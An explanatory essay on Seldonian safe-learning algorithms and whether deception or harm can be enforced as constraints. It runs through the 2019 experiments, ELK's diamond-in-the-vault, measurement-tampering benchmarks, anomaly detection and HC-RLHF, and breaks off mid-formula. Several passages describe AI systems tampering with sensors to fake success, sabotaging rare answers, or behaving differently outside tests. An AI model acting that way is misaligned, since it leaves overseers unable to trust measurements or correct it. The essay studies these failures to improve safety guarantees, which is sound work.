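# Deception, manipulation and power-seeking as constraints in Seldonian safe learning

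## How Seldonian algorithms work and what they guarantee

Seldonian algorithms are machine-learning algorithms that check the models they produce. The user defines an undesirable behaviour, sets a limit on it, and chooses the maximum acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model that exceeds the limit. If the data do not provide enough evidence that a model stays within the limit, the algorithm returns no model. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) set out the general form of the approach. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories who works with probabilities, unlike Asimov's robots, which obey absolute laws.

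The 2019 paper applied the method to the gap in prediction error between male and female students and to low blood sugar in simulated people with diabetes, both of which are easy to measure. AI safety researchers worry about other behaviour, such as a system deceiving people, manipulating them, or gathering power that nobody meant it to have. The mathematics allows a constraint on any of these. The value of such a constraint would depend on what the guarantee covers and assumes, and the guarantee covers less than a first reading suggests.

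### Why a penalty gives no assurance

An ordinary machine-learning algorithm searches a set of possible models, Θ, for the model θ that maximises an objective f(θ). If the model predicts students' grades, for instance, f might be the negative of the mean squared error. The algorithm estimates f from the training sample because it doesn't have the true value, which is an average over everyone the model could be used on.

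This search can produce bad behaviour even when nobody built it in. Thomas and colleagues constructed an artificial hiring problem with two equally large groups of applicants, no bias in the records, and a straight line as the best possible predictor of aptitude from résumé quality. They fitted least-squares lines to 10,000 separate training sets of 1,000 applicants each. On average, the lines over-predicted one group's aptitude relative to the other's by 0.67, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. More data would not help, since the gap stays at 0.67 even with an infinite sample. The objective causes the gap, because minimising squared error on noisy résumés pulls every prediction towards the middle. This overestimates people of low aptitude and underestimates people of high aptitude, so it affects the two groups differently because their average aptitudes differ.

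The obvious fix is to add a penalty and maximise f(θ) − λ·|gap|, where λ sets how much accuracy the search should give up for a smaller gap. Choosing λ is hard because the user does not know in advance how large either quantity will be. In the hiring problem, a λ of about 4.9 brings the average gap down to 0.1, but Thomas and colleagues could find that number only by generating far more data than a real user would have. Whatever the value of λ, the penalty applies only to the gap in the sample. With few data, the search can find a line whose gap is zero for the people in the sample and large for everybody else. In the simulations, heavy penalties on small samples did produce lines that discriminated badly, and the user cannot tell from the output when this has happened.

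One could also remove the bad models from Θ before the search begins. That requires knowing which models are bad, and nobody knows which settings of a large neural network's weights make it a bad model.

### A constraint on the algorithm

Thomas and colleagues move the requirement from the model to the algorithm that produces it. The designer of an algorithm a faces what they call a Seldonian optimisation problem:

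maximise f(a) over all algorithms a in a set A,
subject to Pr(g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ_i for every i from 1 to n.

Here D is the whole training dataset, and a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns when it trains on D. Each constraint function g_i assigns a number to every model, and a value above zero means that the model behaves undesirably. For example, to limit an error gap to 0.05, the user sets g(θ) = |gap of θ| − 0.05. The user also picks δ_i, the largest acceptable probability that training returns a model with g_i above zero. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) reverses the inequality inside the probability. Finding the best algorithm is generally intractable, so an algorithm counts as Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints, however well it does on f.

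The probability in the constraint comes from the randomness of the dataset D. A given model's g is either above zero or not, but a different draw of students or patients would have led to a different model. The constraint requires that if someone collected a great many complete datasets from the same source and ran the algorithm once on each, at most a share of roughly δ of the runs would return a model with g above zero. A real user has only one dataset and one model, so the guarantee applies to the procedure, much as the 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method for computing intervals.

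So δ is a different number from the rate at which a model misbehaves, even when both happen to be 5%. Thomas and colleagues use the example of a tumour classifier, where the user might define g to be at or below zero exactly when the chance of calling a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1%. The 0.1% limit is part of g and applies to the model, while δ applies to the training process. With δ = 0.05, up to one training run in twenty may yield a classifier that misses more than 0.1% of malignant tumours. The constraint doesn't limit how many more, although in practice the tests described below pass classifiers that far exceed the limit much less often than those that barely exceed it.

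When there are several constraints, the guarantee applies to each one separately, at its own confidence level. With three constraints at δ = 0.05 each, the probability that the returned model violates at least one can be as high as 0.15. A user who wants all three to hold together with 95% confidence has to divide the 0.05 among them or combine them into a single constraint function g.

### From a dataset to a model, or to none

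Seldonian algorithms usually have two stages, each with its own part of the data. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from Thomas's group at UMass Amherst, calls these parts candidate data and safety data.

Candidate selection uses the first part of the data to search for one model that scores well on f and also looks likely to pass the later safety test. The designer knows the test's formula and how many records are set aside for it, so the search can compute the bound the test would produce if the safety data resembled the candidate data. The general-purpose version doubles the margin, because a model that only just passes on the data used to select it will usually do worse on new data.

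The safety test then computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g from the safety data and rejects the candidate if the bound is above zero. The split matters because the search picked the candidate partly for looking safe on the candidate data, so its results there tend to overstate its safety. Thomas and colleagues gave the test 80% of the data in their regression algorithms. UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* gives it 60%, describes the choice as arbitrary, and leaves the best split an open question.

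All of the assurance comes from the safety test, which passes a violating candidate with probability at most δ, however that candidate was found. The search can therefore be as crude or opaque as the designer likes, and can even use a penalty, but a poor search often leaves the user without a solution.

If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF). There may have been too little data, or the user may have wanted something impossible, such as two fairness criteria that no model can meet together. Telling the user which of these happened is an open problem. Thomas and colleagues count NSF as acceptable behaviour, with g(NSF) ≤ 0. That suits applications with a fallback, such as keeping a patient on the present treatment. They concede that the formulation may not be viable where somebody has to make a decision regardless.

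Because NSF counts as acceptable, δ limits bad models as a share of all runs, including those that end in NSF. Suppose every candidate in some application is over the limit and the test wrongly passes 4% of them. The algorithm satisfies its constraint at δ = 0.05, yet every model it returns violates the limit. The rarer acceptable models are among the candidates, the less likely it is that a model that passes the test is acceptable.

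Retrying weakens the guarantee. A user who gets NSF will be tempted to adjust something and run the algorithm again, but Thomas and colleagues note that over k runs the probability of returning a bad model can reach min{1, kδ}. At δ = 0.05, that probability can reach 1 after twenty runs, which leaves no guarantee.

### A thousand held-out outputs

Suppose a person can mark each of a model's outputs as bad or acceptable, and the user will tolerate a bad rate of at most 5%. Then g(θ) is the true bad rate minus 0.05. Suppose also that δ = 0.05 and the safety data consist of 1,000 independent outputs from the candidate.

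The strictly Seldonian test uses Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent quantities that lie within a known range. It gives the upper bound

sample average + b·√(ln(1/δ) / (2m)),

where m is the number of outputs and b the width of the range. Scoring each bad output as 1 and every other as 0 makes b equal to 1, so the margin is √(ln 20 / 2000) = 0.0387, or 3.9 percentage points. A candidate with 10 bad outputs has an observed rate of 1% and an upper bound of 4.9%, and it passes. With 20 bad outputs the bound is 5.9% and the algorithm returns NSF, even though the observed rate is less than half the limit. The cut-off falls between 11 and 12.

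The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of outputs, so halving it takes four times as many. With fewer than 600 outputs, the margin exceeds 5 points and even a candidate with no bad outputs fails. At the current sample size, tightening δ to 0.01 raises the margin only to 4.8 points, but that is enough to fail a candidate with 3 bad outputs.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution within the range, which is why it is so cautious. A model whose true bad rate was a shade over 5% would get through, with 11 or fewer bad outputs, far less than once in a million tries, where δ would have allowed one in twenty. Thomas and colleagues therefore also use Student's t-test, a standard statistical method, which gives the bound

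sample average + t·s/√m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the sample, and t is a multiplier that depends on δ and m (about 1.65 in this case). The same thousand outputs fare very differently:

| Bad outputs in 1,000 | Hoeffding bound | Result | Student's t bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.87% | passes | 1.52% | passes |
| 20 | 5.87% | fails | 2.73% | passes |
| 39 | 7.77% | fails | 4.91% | passes |
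| 40 | 7.87% | fails | 5.02% | fails |

The t bound assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is nearly true for large samples but never exactly true of a count. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on reasonable but false assumptions like this quasi-Seldonian. In the example, the false assumption makes little difference, since a model with a true rate just over 5% passes about 6% of the time instead of 5%. The error can be much larger when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and none of the 1,000 outputs is bad. Then s is zero, the margin vanishes, and the candidate passes. But a model with a true rate just over 0.1% produces no bad outputs in 1,000 about 37% of the time, so for rare and serious behaviour the real confidence can be far below 95%.

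Most practical work still accepts the approximation because it needs far less data, as the artificial hiring problem shows. With a limit of 0.1 on the gap and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding version of the algorithm needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time. The t-test version needed around 10,000, and its failure rate stayed below 5%. Thomas and colleagues point out that high-risk medical research relies on the same approximations, and they want designers to state their assumptions openly. UMass Amherst does this in a credit-risk tutorial for its own software, which describes the algorithms as "technically quasi-Seldonian" because they use the t-test.

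### Predicting grades

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithms on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The algorithms used nine entrance-exam scores to predict each student's grade point average (GPA, on a scale from 0 to 4) over the first three semesters. The researchers defined undesirable behaviour as a difference of more than 0.05 GPA points between the average prediction errors for men and women, and set δ to 0.05. They measured the errors by predicting each student's GPA with a model trained on all the other students.

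Three standard methods (least-squares regression, a small neural network and a random forest) over-predicted for men and under-predicted for women, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28 points. Three versions of a quasi-Seldonian regression algorithm had gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01 and returned a model every time, though their squared error was slightly higher. The researchers also tried adding a penalty, which left a gap of 0.26 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.04 with a weight of 1.0. A well-tuned penalty can therefore come close to the Seldonian result on average, but the user has no way of knowing beforehand which weight will work.

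The training sets in this experiment were almost identical, each missing a single student, so the result shows the size of the gap but little about how often training goes wrong from one dataset to the next, which is what δ limits. A companion experiment on the same students is better evidence of that. Its classifiers predicted whether a student's GPA would reach 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. For every dataset size, Thomas and colleagues drew 250 training samples and tested the resulting classifiers on a larger set of other students. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers kept their failure rates below 5% throughout. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two fairness methods from other researchers, each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition, and on small samples they often failed even under the definitions they were designed for. To keep failures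 this rare, the Seldonian algorithms frequently returned NSF on small samples and, in some cases, sacrificed accuracy.

### Adjusting insulin doses

The other main experiment concerns reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from actions and their outcomes. Here the policy is a bolus calculator, which calculates how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar too high, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, dangerously low blood sugar that can lead to confusion, coma or death.

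Thomas and colleagues used a simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The insulin calculator has two adjustable numbers, and an imagined physician supplies a range for each. Each simulated day had three meals of random size at random times and used one random pair of settings from those ranges. The algorithm used the resulting records to choose one of 27 smaller regions within the physician's ranges or keep the ranges unchanged. The objective penalized deviations from the target blood sugar in both directions, with heavier penalties on the low side. The constraint was that a new policy must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar compared with the physician's ranges, with δ = 0.05.

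Two details differ from the two-stage scheme. First, the records come from the old policy, so the algorithm has to estimate what a new policy would have done. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded days whose settings the new policy would have chosen more often. Second, with only 27 candidates, the algorithm doesn't need to split the data. It tests every candidate on all the data, at a stricter level for each bound (δ/28), so that all the bounds hold together with a probability of about 95%.

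In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more prevalent. It sometimes returned a new policy with as little as a month of data, and always did with about five months. The comparison algorithm, essentially the same program without the constraint, returned a new policy every time. With little data, that policy often made low blood sugar more prevalent, even though the objective penalised low blood sugar. Penalties have the same weakness here as in the hiring problem, but here it could be fatal.

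Zero failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the failure rate is under 5%, because a true rate much above 1.5% would very probably have produced at least one failure. Those trials used a single simulated adult. Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment on all ten adults in the simulator, with four definitions of undesirable behaviour and 32 trials for each combination, and the failure rate stayed well below 5% every time. All of these results come from simulation, and they present them as a proof of principle, listing many issues to settle before any clinical use.

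### Two ways to state a constraint

Hardly any user could write down the value of g for a given neural network. Thomas and colleagues instead require users to supply a sample estimate, ĝ, which is easier. It is computed from data, and its expected value is g.

In the grade classifier, the user types a formula. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the group's account for general readers, gives the example

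|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1,

where FN is the false negative rate, here the share of students with a GPA of 3.0 or more whom the classifier places below it. The software computes a confidence interval for each rate in the formula and combines the intervals into a bound on the whole expression. This extends the method to ratios and other expressions for which no unbiased sample estimate is available.

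The second way is to label records. A doctor could look through daily traces of blood sugar and mark the days that contain hypoglycaemia. (The main insulin experiment computed a severity score from the readings, but the same algorithm accepts labels.) Each marked day counts as −1 and every other day as 0. Writing H for the record of a day, r′(H) for its label, θ₀ for the old policy and θ for the new one, the constraint function is

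g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ],

which is above zero exactly when bad days have become more frequent. Notice that this is a comparison with the old policy. If the old policy was poor, the limit is lax. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* treats labelling as a particularly simple extension of the basic algorithm. The person who labels the days needs no idea which settings cause hypoglycaemia, but does have to recognise it in the record, which is a fair assumption for blood sugar.

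UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* implements the method in Python and includes a graphical interface for specifying constraints. It supports only models with a fixed set of parameters, so it excludes random forests. The group also lists later papers that extend the framework, including work on corrupted training data, models trained in one city and used in another, and machine-checked proofs of the guarantees.

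### What the authors leave out

Thomas and colleagues state at the start of the 2019 paper that the framework does not give machines a notion of morality or human-like values, and does not prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the paper, also said that in general nobody can guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. UMass Amherst explains that the guarantees hold with high probability because, in practice, an algorithm that had to be certain of causing no harm could never act.

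*Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which compares Seldonian bounds with another type of guarantee, adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else trained. This limit matters to anyone who buys a language model instead of building one. The safety test would still work on a bought model, since it is valid for any candidate, but it could only accept or reject the model.

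The insulin experiment contains a mild case of behaviour outside the constraint. Thomas and colleagues had included only low blood sugar in g, so the guarantee did not cover high blood sugar, and the new policies often increased the time the simulated patient spent with it. When they reran the experiment with a constraint on high blood sugar, the algorithm returned NSF in all 32 trials. This was correct, because each of the 27 options either increased the time with high blood sugar or did worse on the objective.

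## What a safety goal needs before it can serve as a constraint

To constrain high blood sugar, Thomas and colleagues only had to write the constraint, because the readings that show low blood sugar also show high blood sugar. No comparable reading exists for deception. A user can still write a constraint against deception, since the framework sets hardly any conditions on what a constraint may be about, but an algorithm can enforce it only if further conditions are met.

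### Stating a constraint and enforcing it

In the formal problem, g can be any function that assigns a number to every model. A user could define g(θ) as the share of θ's answers that deceive somebody, minus 1%. If "deceive" has a definite meaning, every model has a true share, whether or not anyone can determine it. An algorithm that always returns NSF satisfies any such constraint, because it never returns a model at all. Thomas and colleagues call this algorithm trivially Seldonian and rely on the objective f to give it a low score. So it means little that a Seldonian algorithm exists for a constraint. A useful one must sometimes return a model, and for that it needs evidence about g.

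The designer of each algorithm decides which constraint functions it will accept. The general-purpose algorithm in the 2019 supplement accepts any g for which the user can supply ĝ, a list of independent estimates. A single estimate can be far off, such as a 1 when the true rate is 5%, but the errors must average out to zero because the confidence bound accounts only for random error.

Bounding each part of a formula separately, as the software does for ratios, still requires an unbiased estimate of every part. It therefore doesn't help a user who can't estimate how often a model deceives.

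The user first supplies ĝ, and Thomas and colleagues then define g as the average value of ĝ. If the user has reviewers mark deceptive answers, g is the rate at which those reviewers would mark the model's answers as deceptive, even if the user had something else in mind. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the constraint and still return a model whose deceptions the reviewers don't notice.

### The ability to recognise bad behaviour

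According to the 2019 supplement, the user "only needs the ability to recognize undesirable behavior". This is easier than knowing in advance which models are bad, which some other methods require. UMass Amherst adds that the records can come from simulations, so the user can also label accidents that have not happened yet.

To label records for a behaviour, a person has to have records that contain evidence of it, interpret that evidence correctly, and have time to label enough records. All of this is easy in the insulin experiment. The record of a day is a list of 1,441 blood-sugar readings, one for each minute, and hypoglycaemia is a reading below a threshold, so a short program could do the labelling.

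Some goals can be labeled correctly, but only slowly. Suppose a user wants a model's medical answers to be free of serious mistakes, and a specialist needs an hour to check each answer. The labels are right, so the guarantee holds in full, but the user will have few of them. With a limit of 1% and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding test needs about 15,000 answers to pass even a flawless candidate, which is more than seven years of work for one specialist. An exact test for yes-or-no labels needs only 299 answers, if none of them contains a serious mistake. With either test, the algorithm returns NSF when there are too few labels, so the user finds out about the shortage.

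Faulty labels give no such warning. Suppose less expert reviewers check the answers, overlook half of the serious mistakes and never mark a good answer as bad. If 8% of a model's answers contain serious mistakes, the reviewers will mark about 4%. Given enough labels, the model will almost always pass a test with a limit of 5%. More generally, if reviewers catch a share s of the bad answers and wrongly mark a share u of the good ones, the average label is

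s·p + u·(1 − p),

where p is the true rate of bad answers. Collecting more labels gives a better estimate of this quantity, not of p.

A user who knows s and u can solve for p. In the example, lowering the limit on marked answers to 2.5% would hold the true rate to 5%. But to learn s, somebody has to check a sample of answers properly, which again takes a specialist an hour per answer. The value of s also has to be right for the candidate being tested. Reviewers who catch half of one model's mistakes might catch a tenth of another's if the second model writes more persuasively.

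When labels are costly or faulty, a better check exists but is hard to pay for. For other goals, the record contains no evidence of whether the goal was met, so even the most careful expert would label the record no more accurately than a novice.

### The diamond in the vault

The usual illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes a hypothetical model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that searches for actions whose predicted footage people like. In the running example, the system guards a diamond in a vault. Some plans keep thieves out, while others tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whether or not there is one.

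The model has to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly, so the information that the camera is unreliable is somewhere inside it. That information is the "latent knowledge" of the title, and the open problem is how to train the model to report it.

If the tampering is good enough, footage of an empty vault is identical to footage of a full one, and even a careful person asked to label them will mark both as fine.

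Adding sensors helps only as long as fooling all of them is harder than guarding the diamond. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that repeatedly hardening the measurements can produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically. The years of good results would not have shown whether the system was selecting actions to protect the diamond or to produce good readings, because until the failure, protecting the diamond was the best way to produce good readings.

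In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a dataset from the story. They define measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements at once to make the result look good. The dataset, one of four in the paper, consists of short Python programs. Each program begins with a vault, a list containing a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" carry out a few actions, and three things are then measured: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. The diamond is safe if the list still contains a diamond object at the end.

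In one example, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond into the vault and rewrites the functions that report shine and print the contents. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive.

The data consists of a trusted set, where every measurement agrees with the truth, and an untrusted set, where measurements and truth sometimes differ. This split represents a change that could happen during training. While a model imitates human demonstrations, people understand its actions well enough to rule out tampering, but they may no longer understand them after reinforcement learning has rewarded the model for good measurements. Labelling part of the untrusted set by hand isn't a realistic solution, because that set represents the cases people can't judge.

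The researchers do know the truth, since they wrote the programs, and they use it to score methods for detecting tampering. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fall short of the best possible performance. The tampering comes from hand-written templates, so the results are evidence about how well people could detect it, but not about how often a trained model would do it.

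### Models that no record can separate

The vault is a case of a general argument about what data can establish:

1. A safety test learns how a candidate behaves only from recorded data.
2. Two candidates can produce records with the same distribution and still differ in the property people care about.
3. Therefore a test on those records passes both candidates with the same probability.

Suppose one candidate guards the diamond and the other fakes the footage, and the footage has the same distribution in both cases. A Seldonian test may pass the faker with probability at most δ. Because the test passes both candidates with the same probability, it also passes the guard with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the algorithm would have to reject the guard at least 95% of the time, so it behaves almost like the trivial algorithm that always returns NSF. A larger sample doesn't help, because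 the two distributions match at any sample size. Statisticians call a property identifiable when the distribution of the data determines it, and the safety of the diamond is not identifiable from the footage.

The argument depends on the second premise, and whether that premise is true depends on what is recorded. It is false for blood sugar, because the record contains the quantity being constrained. It would also be false for the vault if someone opened the door and looked inside on randomly chosen days. A goal that can't be measured from one record can therefore be measurable from a better one, so the first question about a supposedly unmeasurable goal is whether it would be practical to record more. For some goals, more recording may not help. For example, people who have come to believe something false can't report that they are mistaken, because they don't know it.

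### Looking inside the model

The first premise is too narrow. The sample estimate ĝ takes the model as an input along with the data, so it can depend on the model's internal workings. The guard and the faker produce the same footage by different computations, so ĝ can have different values for the two. This defeats the argument in principle, because two models that matched in every internal detail would be the same model.

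Somebody then has to work out which internal pattern means that the diamond is gone. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The obvious way to learn this mapping is from labelled examples, but people can reliably label only the cases they can judge. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why this falls short even when every label is correct. "Tell the truth" and "say what the questioner believes" then give the same answer in every example, so training does not favour either. The identifiability problem now applies to the interpreter instead of the footage, because two interpreters can agree on every labelled case and still disagree about the tampered camera.

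ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method meant to work without an interpreter. It uses cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted footage shows a diamond. On a new case, a detector would check whether that reason still explains the prediction. If it doesn't, nobody has to know what the new explanation is. The weakness is that a new kind of lock, or a thief with an unfamiliar plan, could change the explanation while the diamond stays safe. A detector that raised the alarm every time the explanation changed would leave the user with NSF.

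In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston (2025) tested many such detectors on language models designed to behave oddly. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston concludes that the techniques may suit low-stakes applications but need further advances for high-stakes ones. For a safety test, this unevenness is worse than a known, moderate error rate, because a user can correct for a detector that misses 20% of anomalies but not for one whose miss rate on the present candidate is unknown. Probes for lying, which check a language model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, raise the same concern about unknown miss rates.

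### Differences that never show

A sceptic might accept all this but argue that if two models never differ in anything anyone can observe, the difference between them may not matter in practice.

The objection confuses what a model does with what the record contains. The owner of the empty vault has lost a diamond, even if the record doesn't show it. A patient who takes the wrong drug on a model's confident advice is harmed, even if they never learn what caused their complications. A better record could have shown both harms.

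The objection is much stronger when two models give the same output for every possible input. They will then do the same harm in the same circumstances, so a user who cares only about outcomes has no reason to tell them apart. The difference matters only to a user whose goal concerns something inside the model, such as an intention to mislead, and it may be wise to replace that goal with one about effects.

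A safety test can't establish that two models always behave alike. It covers only a sample of outputs under particular conditions, so it can miss real differences in behaviour. If a model sabotages one answer in 100,000, a test of 1,000 answers will contain no sabotage about 99% of the time. If a model misbehaves only outside of tests, the test will miss it however many answers it collects.

### Proxy error

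A user who can't measure the goal property has to constrain a proxy, something measurable that is supposed to go along with it. Let g*(θ) be the goal property and g(θ) the proxy, both expressed as rates minus the same limit. Then for every model

g*(θ) = g(θ) + proxy error(θ),

where the proxy error is simply g*(θ) − g(θ). A positive error means that the model is worse than it measures. The equation is true by definition and is useful only because the guarantee covers one of its two terms. All that follows for the goal property is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

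g*(a(D)) ≤ proxy error(a(D)).

If nobody knows how large the proxy error can get, this guarantee gives no assurance. An algorithm could satisfy it and still violate the goal every time it returns a model.

In the untrusted training set for the diamond programs, Roger and colleagues made 40% of the cases real positives and 10% fake positives. In another 35% all three measurements are negative, and in the last 15% they disagree. When the diamond is safe, all the measurements are almost always positive, so the diamond is gone in nearly all the cases where they disagree. Suppose a candidate's outputs had this mix and the safety test counted a diamond as lost whenever any measurement was negative. The measured loss rate would be 50% and the true rate about 60%, a proxy error of ten percentage points.

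The dataset has 20,000 untrusted cases. With that many independent outputs and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding margin is 0.9 points, so the upper bound on the loss rate would be 50.9%. A million outputs would cut the margin to 0.1 points but leave the ten-point error unchanged.

If the user knew that the proxy error never exceeded ten points, lowering the limit by ten points would restore a guarantee about g*. The error is known in this example only because the researchers built the dataset, and for a real model it is unknown. It also varies between models, and candidate selection searches for models with a low g, which can result from either a low g* or a large proxy error.

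### From a concept to a number

Proxy error can occur without tampering, as it did in the hiring problem, where the constraint limited the difference between two groups' average prediction errors. Thomas and colleagues say they do not suggest that their definition of discrimination captures every type.

A single definition of discrimination can leave out a lot. In the paper's example, the average true aptitudes of the two groups are +1 and −1, so a predictor whose average errors differ by at most 0.1 must give the groups average predictions at least 1.9 apart. Someone who thinks a fair predictor gives both groups the same average prediction would see this as severe discrimination. A predictor that met that standard would have a gap in average error of 2, three times the gap that ordinary regression produced. No amount of data can settle which of these two definitions "discrimination" refers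 to.

Social scientists have long faced this problem, because they study things like intelligence and socioeconomic status that nobody can observe directly. They call such a thing a construct, and a measure valid to the extent that it captures its intended construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, 2021) brought these ideas to machine learning and argues that many of the harms discussed in research on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure.

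Several kinds of validity can be checked when reviewers mark answers as deceptive. A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct. A rubric that lists only false statements fails this test, since a model can deceive with true statements that leave out the important fact. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing, for instance if reviewers catch deceptions that somebody planted on purpose. It has discriminant validity if it does not pick up something else instead. Reviewers who mark answers that are honest but mistaken are partly measuring error.

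*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach et al., 2025) divides measurement into stages. Researchers start with a broad background concept and turn it into an explicit definition (a "systematized concept"). They then build an instrument, such as a rubric or an automatic classifier, and apply it to get measurements.

Proxy error has two sources, and deception involves both. The definition may leave out part of what people meant, and the instrument may fail to detect what the definition covers. The fake positives in the vault are failures of the instrument, because everyone agrees on what it means for the diamond to be there. The dispute about fair predictions is entirely about the definition, because both quantities are easy to compute.

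Even for hypoglycaemia, the user has to define what to constrain. Thomas and colleagues ask whether a constraint should limit the time a patient spends with low blood sugar or give extra weight to severe episodes, and whether a slight increase in mild episodes is acceptable in exchange for much less high blood sugar. They leave those decisions to the practitioner. A physician can make them by considering the readings and the patient, and can see afterwards whether the choice was good.

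Validity checks can show that a proxy is bad, and a proxy that passes many of them deserves more trust. But they usually produce a judgement, or a correlation across the models already examined. The safety test needs an upper bound on the proxy's error for the specific model the search has just produced.

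## A learned harm score as the constraint on a language model

A user can write a formula for a gap in prediction error, but not for the harmfulness of a language model's answer, and people can't read thousands of answers after every training run. Researchers therefore have people compare a limited number of answers and train a second model to predict their judgements. The second model can then score any new answer.

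*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) puts a learned score of this kind under a Seldonian constraint. Its method, HC-RLHF, limits harm, but formally the same method would work for any property on which people can compare two answers, such as deceptiveness. The strengths and weaknesses of HC-RLHF therefore matter well beyond the paper's own experiments.

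### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. Next, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the probability that people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ to be

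σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. If two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either, and if one scores 2 points higher, people choose it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

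E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(θ, reference model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the model θ has moved from the fine-tuned model it started as. Without this second term, the quality of the answers tends to fall.

### A separate score for harm

A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, the more complete answer is both more helpful and more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled each answer as safe or harmful. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which include violence, privacy violations, misinformation about safety, and unethical conduct such as lying.

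The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and the labels trained a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The labels also gave the cost model a zero. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and harmful and fix its score at 0. Their training loss contains the usual preference term plus a term for each labelled answer,

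−log σ(s·C(x, y)),

where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. This pushes harmful answers above zero and safe answers below it.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the safety requirement as C ≤ 0 for every answer. Reinforcement learning can't readily enforce that, so they settled for a limit on the average cost, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. They enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Writing τ for the limit and leaving out the KL term, the algorithm maximises

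E[r(x, y) − λ·(C(x, y) − τ)],

a form that also appears in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025). This is a penalty whose weight adjusts itself. While the average cost is over the limit, λ rises, and once the average is under the limit, λ falls. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable one.

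Three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, reduced the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is good evidence that a learned harm score can guide training, because people judged the result. But it gives no assurance about the next training run, because the multiplier responds to the average harm score during training and nothing in the algorithm checks the finished model against the limit.

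### Adding a safety test

HC-RLHF adds that check. The constraint function is

g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ,

where τ is the user's limit on the average cost and is at most zero. The cost model trains on pairs from *BeaverTails* (2023), a public dataset with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmfulness. The data for candidate selection and the safety test are prompts.

Candidate selection resembles Safe RLHF with a stricter limit. The algorithm maximises the reward subject to

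average cost + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,
K = 4·t₁/√B + 2·t₂/√m,

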